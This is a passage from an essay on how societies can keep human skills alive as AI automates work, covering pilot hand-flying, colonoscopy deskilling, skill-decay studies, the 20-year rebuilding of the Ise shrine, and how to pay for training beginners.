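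Smaller failures are easier to guard against, because users can keep a second or third system ready. If three AI systems are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, all three are down together one millionth of the time. But if a shared cause, such as a power cut or a flaw in software they all use, stops all three 0.1% of the time, they are down together about a thousand times as often. Spare systems therefore give good protection against one supplier going out of business, which is all the accounting firm that lost its software needed. They give much less protection against anything that affects every supplier.

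### Judging work that people can no longer do

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, warns of the kind of complacency that caught out the accounting firm. Rohde argues, without reporting a new study, that managers who see good output hire fewer beginners, and their firms gradually lose the people who could diagnose an unfamiliar fault. The paper's evidence on the quality of AI-written code comes from 2025 or earlier and is out of date. Its finding from a 2025 trial holds up better. Experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster, so even skilled people can misjudge how much a tool is helping them.

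People can often check work they couldn't do themselves. Tests, for example, can show whether a program does what its users need. One AI can also look for mistakes in another's work, though both may miss the same ones.

Human checking can do harm when the machine is much more accurate. Suppose an AI gets 99% of cases right, an expert gets 90% right, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 cases, a hospital that always sided with the expert would correct 9 of the AI's 10 mistakes but introduce 99 new ones. The expert is useful only if the hospital has another way to settle disagreements, such as a further test or a longer examination.

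Human judgement therefore matters most where nothing else can settle a question quickly. Nuclear tests could settle weapons designers' questions until testing stopped. In medicine and law, as Cai argued, clear answers often come late or never. People also have to decide whether an AI is pursuing the right aim, for example whether a treatment plan should give a patient more time or more comfort. They need to understand the choices, but they may not need to be able to carry out the treatment.

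### Lasting dependence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI breaking down or seizing power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, they need people less, and the economy, culture and government may drift away from what people want. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. People who have lost economic power may also lack the political power to reverse the change.

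Keeping a skill gives people some protection, because they can refuse a machine supplier's terms. If a hospital's own doctors could read its scans for $2 million a year, the hospital would not pay an AI supplier much more than that for work of the same quality. If no doctors can read scans, only competition between suppliers limits the price. Competition may be enough, and a model that the hospital runs on its own computers would also help.

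But these remedies deal with the power of one supplier, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about the position of people in general. Keeping skills alive may not improve that position much either. Professional Go players are as skilled as ever, but this gives them no control over Go programs. A skill gives people influence only if others need them to use it, or if they could realistically take the work back from machines. Laws and who owns AI probably matter more.

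Depending on others is not new. Most people in cities could not grow their own food, but farmers need things from cities in return. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems, and the institutions that run on them, might need very little from most people.

A society that regretted losing a skill could use AI to train people again, as researchers used AlphaZero's games to teach grandmasters. This does less to address concerns about dependence on machines, because learners would still rely on them during the years of training, and the machines' owners would have to agree.

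### If AI never made mistakes

Better AI weakens some of these reasons for people to keep a skill and leaves others untouched.

| Reason for people to keep a skill | If AI never made mistakes |
|---|---|
| The machine may fail, or somebody may withdraw it | Still applies to power cuts, wars and suppliers' decisions |
| People need to check its work | Mostly disappears, except for judging its aims |
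| The skill is the route to another one | Applies only if people still need the other skill |
| People value it for itself | Still applies |
| People could become permanently dependent | Becomes stronger, because fewer people would have a reason to do the work themselves |

Even the need for checking would not disappear at once, because somebody would first have to establish that the AI had stopped making mistakes. In fields without a quick, objective test, that takes people who can still judge the work independently. The designers who trusted their programs during the test pause had no evidence that those programs were free of mistakes.

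The number of skilled people needed also depends on the reason for keeping the skill. If people have to check AI's work as it is done, every hospital or firm that uses AI needs some skilled staff. Insuring against a catastrophe might take a few hundred people per skill, spread across several regions and training successors. People who value a skill for itself need somewhere to learn it, and in Hawaii one willing teacher was enough to start.

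## What keeps skills alive, and how well does it work?

Airlines, hospitals, navies and shrines have tried to keep up skills that people no longer use enough in their daily work. Some measures give people practice at the hard parts. Others bring beginners and experts together, or give both a reason to make the effort. The evidence is best for practice, though most of it comes from people who had only just learned the skill.

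### Keeping experts in practice

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, treats the resulting loss of skill as a safety risk. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, with different parts of the automation switched off. The captain decides when to do this, based on the weather, the traffic, and how tired and experienced the crew are. This practice costs little because the flights are taking place anyway, but it makes the crew busier.

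This advice is not binding. Separate rules require airlines to train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, such as recovering from a stall. But the FAA warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that their results may not show how skilled they are. It suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. Casner's team suspected something similar about how airlines rehearse instrument failures.

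Recent practice does seem to matter. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. Casner tested only 16 pilots, so hand-flying skills may be less durable than his study suggested. However, the long-haul and short-haul pilots may have differed in other ways. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend giving long-haul crews extra training or letting them fly short routes as well.

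Nobody knows how much hand flying pilots need to keep their skills. The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) reports a survey of 118 lung specialists in ten countries. Of the specialists, 84% wanted training sessions without AI, and 70% supported formal rules such as a minimum number of procedures done without it. The paper compares these minimums to the hours of manual flying that it says the FAA requires, but the FAA's guidance discourages such quotas. The survey measured opinions in a speciality where few doctors yet use much AI.

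Several medical groups have proposed regular "AI-off" practice. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest switching the AI off for periods of routine work or practising on a simulator, in their letter about the Polish colonoscopy study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They also want hospitals to track doctors' results with AI separately from their results without it. The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies* reports a similar proposal from Omer Ahmad of University College London, and the European Society for Organ Transplantation makes one in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. In reply to the letters, the Polish team said researchers should first find out whether the loss of skill is real and then develop ways to prevent it.

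The colonoscopy studies give little reason to assume that working some sessions without AI is enough to maintain skills. Doctors in both the Polish and the Japanese studies kept doing some examinations without AI, and their detection rate in those examinations fell in Poland but not in Japan. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the Japanese study, calls its result reassuring but notes that the AI's developers were on the research team. Neither study varied how much work doctors did without AI, which a trial could do by randomly assigning them different amounts.

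Switching AI off can also harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in about 8 more of every 100 examinations once they had AI. If AI caused the whole difference, a doctor who switched it off for 20 examinations would miss polyps in one or two patients. Making AI permanently less accurate, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, would put every patient at risk. Practising on simulators avoids this problem. For scans, doctors could also write down their own findings before they see the AI's. This takes longer, but doctors would practise on every case and patients would still get the AI's help.

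The US Navy has brought back celestial navigation, the skill of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, after largely ceasing to teach it. The Naval Academy dropped it in 2006 and resumed teaching it in 2015. According to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), officers might need it if satellites, electrical systems or computers failed. The academy fitted three hours of theory into an existing course, and nearly 600 students a year also encountered the method on summer voyages.

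Three hours of teaching is a small commitment, but it isn't enough to produce navigators. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reported that students would not become skilled with a sextant, the instrument for measuring the height of a star. According to Ocean Navigator, the Navy had already restored training in 2011 for the navigators and assistant navigators of surface warships. This division is sensible because a ship needs only one or two people who can do the work. Arneson reports the hours taught and the number of students who attended, but not how accurately they could find a ship's position.

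The Navy also acted while it still had teachers. The academy stopped teaching the method for only nine years, so many officers who had learned it there were probably still serving. By contrast, the Hawaiians who wanted to revive long-distance navigation had to look for a teacher in Micronesia.

### How much practice is enough?

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. After about six and a half months without using a skill, people had lost half of the accuracy they had gained, but they took 13 months to lose half of the speed they had gained. Someone who still works quickly may therefore be making more mistakes than before.

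These averages cover very different skills. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill at managing a patient's airway in an emergency declines four to six months after training. Keyhole surgery skills decline after six to eight months, and skill at inserting a dialysis catheter declines only after a year. A single rule for how often doctors must practice their skills would require too much practice of some and too little of others.

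Small amounts of practice can prevent the decline. Joosten, Hillemans and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, taught 38 people, mostly medical students, to sew and tie a stitch using keyhole instruments. They practised at home for nine hours over two weeks, with a cheap wooden box and a tablet computer. Half then stopped, while the rest kept practising for at least 30 minutes every two weeks. An expert who didn't know which group each person was in scored the stitches from videos, on a scale where 8 is perfect and higher scores are worse.

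| | After training | Three months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken, with practice | 218 seconds | 221 seconds | 189 seconds |
| Time taken, without practice | 196 seconds | 289 seconds | 309 seconds |
| Quality score, with practice | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Quality score, without practice | 20 | 25 | 30 |

The practice took about six and a half hours over six months, less than the original training. Nearly everyone in the group that was supposed to stop practicing broke the rules by warming up before the tests, so the true loss of skill was probably larger than the tests measured. The trial compared only one practice schedule with no practice, so it can't show whether half an hour a month would also have worked.

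Some lost skill comes back quickly. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in sewing under magnification. The students had kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 60% of their gain in quality. On a second attempt a few minutes later, they were as fast as they had been after the course, but the quality of their work had not fully recovered. Surgeons returning from a long break might therefore feel ready before the quality of their work has recovered.

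All these students were beginners, and researchers know much less about experts. The review *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found that few studies were designed to measure skill loss and that little data exists on senior doctors. People who have used a skill for decades probably lose it more slowly, so the students' figures may overstate how much practice experts need. The figures are more relevant to a trainee who learns a procedure in a short course and then lets a machine do it.

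### Paying for beginners and their teachers

Keeping experts in practice doesn't train their successors. If beginners' work is no longer worth enough to cover the cost of training them, someone else has to pay the difference.

One way to keep skills alive is to tax employers and let them spend the money on training. Since 2017, British employers with a yearly wage bill above £3 million have paid an apprenticeship levy of 0.5% on the amount above that. Apprenticeship starts in England fell from about 495,000 in 2016–17 to about 376,000 the following year. Part of the drop followed a rush to start before the rules changed, but numbers stayed lower afterwards. Employers also shifted towards higher-level apprenticeships, many of them for existing staff. A levy can therefore make firms pay for training without increasing the number of beginners who learn from experts.

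Governments can also pay for junior posts. In the United States, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, gives teaching hospitals money towards training residents, so their posts depend less on what their labour is worth. But Beane found that residents in robotic surgery can keep their posts and still get very little practice. Surgical residents must also log minimum numbers of operations, but this protects their training only if the log shows how much of each operation they did.

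A few employers have said they will protect junior posts because of AI. IBM, for example, plans to triple its American entry-level hiring in 2026. It is too early to know whether the plan works, because nobody hired under it has had time to become an expert. To find out, IBM would have to track how many recruits stay and what they can do without AI after several years.

Firms can also decide what beginners do after hiring them. Lovett suggests introducing AI in stages, so that new staff first reach a certain level without it, and setting aside time or places to practice without it. Both measures somewhat reduce the firm's output while beginners learn. Lovett offers them as hypotheses to test, and adds that some workplaces may adapt without any special rules.

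### Rebuilding a shrine every 20 years

The shrine complex at Ise, in Japan, keeps building skills alive by creating regular work that uses them. About every 20 years, carpenters and other craftspeople replace all 125 buildings with identical new ones. They also remake more than 1,500 garments and ritual objects, according to The Independent. South China Morning Post's *This sacred shrine in Japan has been destroyed and rebuilt* puts the cost at US$390 million and the time at about nine years. Over the 20-year cycle, the cost averages roughly US$20 million a year.

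Visit Mie's *Understanding true “sustainability” as demonstrated by Ise Jingu’s 2000-year-old traditions* says there are several theories about why the shrine is rebuilt every 20 years. One is that this interval gives carpenters the time they need to pass on their skills. In Nikkei Asia's *A virtuous circle*, a shrine official says 20 years is also how long a thatched roof lasts.

Whatever its origin, the interval fits well into a working life. Suppose carpenters work for 45 years, their ages are evenly spread, and everyone takes part in each rebuilding. The share who have done it before is then

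(45 − interval) / 45

| Years between rebuildings | Rebuildings in one career | Carpenters who have done it before |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or 5 | 78% |
| 20 | 2 or 3 | 56% |
| 30 | 1 or 2 | 33% |
| 40 | 1 or 2 | 11% |
| 50 | 0 or 1 | None |

With a 20-year interval, every carpenter takes part at least twice, first as a beginner and later as someone who can teach. A shorter interval would provide more experienced people but cost more. If the interval were longer than a career, each generation would have to work from records. Fogbank's makers faced a similar gap.

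The cycle can't maintain the carpenters' skills by itself. About 11 years pass between the end of one rebuilding and the start of the next, far longer than people in the skill-loss studies took to lose half of what they had learned. Carpenters therefore need other work in between. The rebuilding gives them experience of the whole job, including parts that nobody would otherwise have a reason to do.

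Ise's history also shows that a skill can survive missed cycles. The first recorded rebuilding was in 690 and the 63rd is due to finish in 2033, an average interval of nearly 22 years instead of the intended 20. Most of the difference comes from a break of more than a century during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Carpenters could presumably start again because they had kept building other shrines and temples.

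A scheme like this suits work whose result should stay the same. It is less useful for surgery or programming, where the tools and the problems change. It also needs someone willing to pay for rebuilding that would otherwise be unnecessary, and most trades have no equivalent of the shrine. An emergency service could borrow the fixed schedule, for example by having experienced staff and beginners work together without computers one day a year.

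Japan also supports individual experts. Under a law passed in 1950, the government recognises outstanding craftspeople and performers, popularly called Living National Treasures, and gives each of them about 2 million yen a year to develop their skill and train successors. The grant compensates experts for teaching, as apprentices' labour used to, but it doesn't give apprentices a living afterwards. If nobody buys the finished work, a beginner has little reason to spend years learning to make it.

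UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, works through governments. Countries that have joined its 2003 convention on intangible heritage agree to protect living traditions, including crafts, by recording them and helping people pass them on. In 2021 UNESCO added canoe-making and navigation from the Caroline Islands, where Mau Piailug learned, to its list of traditions in urgent need of protection. Being on the list can attract attention and money, but it doesn't show how many young people learn the skill. These schemes also choose traditions largely for their cultural value, so they are unlikely to protect skills such as reading a scan or checking a contract.

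### Records, videos and AI that makes people try first

Records are cheap to keep and can help people recover a skill, as the accountants who lost their software found. Videos can teach physical skills too, but the learning may not last as long. In Schildt and colleagues' microsurgery study, students learned either in person from experienced surgeons or from videos alone. The two groups did about equally well at the end of the course. A year later, the video group had slowed by 9.1 minutes and the in-person group by 3.9 minutes.

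This evidence is tentative because the groups were small and all five people who didn't return for the second test had learned from videos. But the video group was slower even after the researchers adjusted for how well each person had done at the end of the course. If larger studies confirm the result, testing people straight after training will underestimate the value of a human teacher.

AI can do more than a video because it can respond to what the learner does. One way to make people try first is to give hints instead of answers, as in the Turkish mathematics trial. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people asked for help more often when doing so lost them fewer points, so even a small penalty may reduce reliance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people relied less on an AI assistant for answers after getting feedback that prompted them to think about how they were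 using it. This may preserve learning, but according to the paper, getting people to do better afterwards than they would have without AI is a further challenge.

*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) reported more impressive results for driving. It tested a system that shares control of a car with a learner and takes into account how its help affects the learner's skill. In two simulator experiments, 60 learners in total practised parallel parking or racing with this system, with ordinary shared control, or alone. Unassisted driving improved up to seven times as much with the system as with ordinary shared control, and learners who used it had half as many collisions as those who practised alone. The sevenfold figure is the best case, and it may be large partly because ordinary shared control taught people very little. But the lower number of collisions suggests how AI could help people learn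 dangerous skills, by letting beginners attempt the hard parts without doing much damage.

Tools like these work only if people use them, and a trainee in a hurry can open another assistant that answers at once. Employers and schools may therefore have to choose which tool beginners use and give them enough time to use it properly.

### Choosing which skills to keep

Half an hour of practice every two weeks comes to 13 hours a year. For one skill, that is less than 1% of a 1,700-hour working year, but 20 such skills would take up about 15%, so most employers would have to choose which skills to maintain.

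The choice depends partly on whether people could relearn a skill in the time available after a machine failed. The table gives some rough judgements.

| Skill | Time available after a failure | Sensible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand | Seconds or minutes | Every pilot stays in practice |
| Navigating by the stars | Hours or days | One or two trained people on each ship |
| Reconciling company and tax accounts | Weeks or months | A few experts and good records |
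| Building a traditional shrine | Years | Regular projects that bring generations together |

A skill that takes years to learn may need protection even if nobody would need it urgently, because its last teachers could retire in the meantime. Lovett argues that a profession is most at risk when AI does the tasks that used to train beginners and they can't easily learn the work elsewhere. By that test, nursing and the building trades are safer than office professions, because their beginners learn mostly through physical work that AI doesn't do.

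Employers also have to decide which parts of a job beginners should do themselves. Tsim and colleagues propose sorting a medical learner's tasks into four kinds:

- *Substitute:* AI does a task that the learner doesn't yet know how to do.
- *Complement:* a learner who already knows the work uses AI to do more than either could alone.
- *Aid:* AI helps, but the learner does the reasoning.
- *Non-Negotiable:* the learner works with a human expert instead of AI, because the task needs human judgement or because handing it over would do too much harm to learning.

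A task can move from one kind to another as the learner improves. Sorting tasks this way is more precise than allowing or banning AI for a whole year group, but it is still a proposal, and it depends on someone sorting them correctly, which learners may not be able to do. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. A teacher would probably have to do the sorting, at least at first.

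Experts who teach can also be wrong about which parts of their own practice matter. It is therefore safer to keep some people doing the whole job than to have everyone practise only the steps that look important.

### Who should pay?

Whoever benefits from a skill should ideally help to pay for it, but the benefits are often spread among many employers. Suppose that training a beginner costs a firm $100,000 more than the beginner's work is worth, and that the trained person later brings whoever employs them a profit of $150,000. If half of the people it trains leave, the firm gets back only $75,000 on average. It would lose money by training them, even though employers as a whole would gain $50,000 per person. The subsidy that would let the firm break even is

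cost of training − (share of trainees who stay × later profit)

In this example it is $25,000. If nine out of ten trainees left, it would be $85,000. A levy on all employers in the profession could pay for it, so firms that hire only experienced people would contribute too.

A levy is less suitable when most of the benefit goes to people outside the profession. Everyone who uses electricity benefits if a country has a few hundred people who could run a power grid without computers, so taxes or electricity bills are a fairer way to pay for them. An airline can include the cost of pilots' practice in its fares if its competitors have to do the same. People who value a craft for itself can support it through donations or by buying what it produces.

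Britain's experience suggests that governments should be careful about what they pay for. A subsidy for each junior post rewards a firm for hiring, whether or not anyone teaches the new hire. A government could hold back part of the money until the trainee passes a test without AI. Firms would then have a reason to provide real practice, but also to choose only beginners who were likely to pass. Testing trainees at the start as well, and basing the payment on how much they improve, would reduce that problem.
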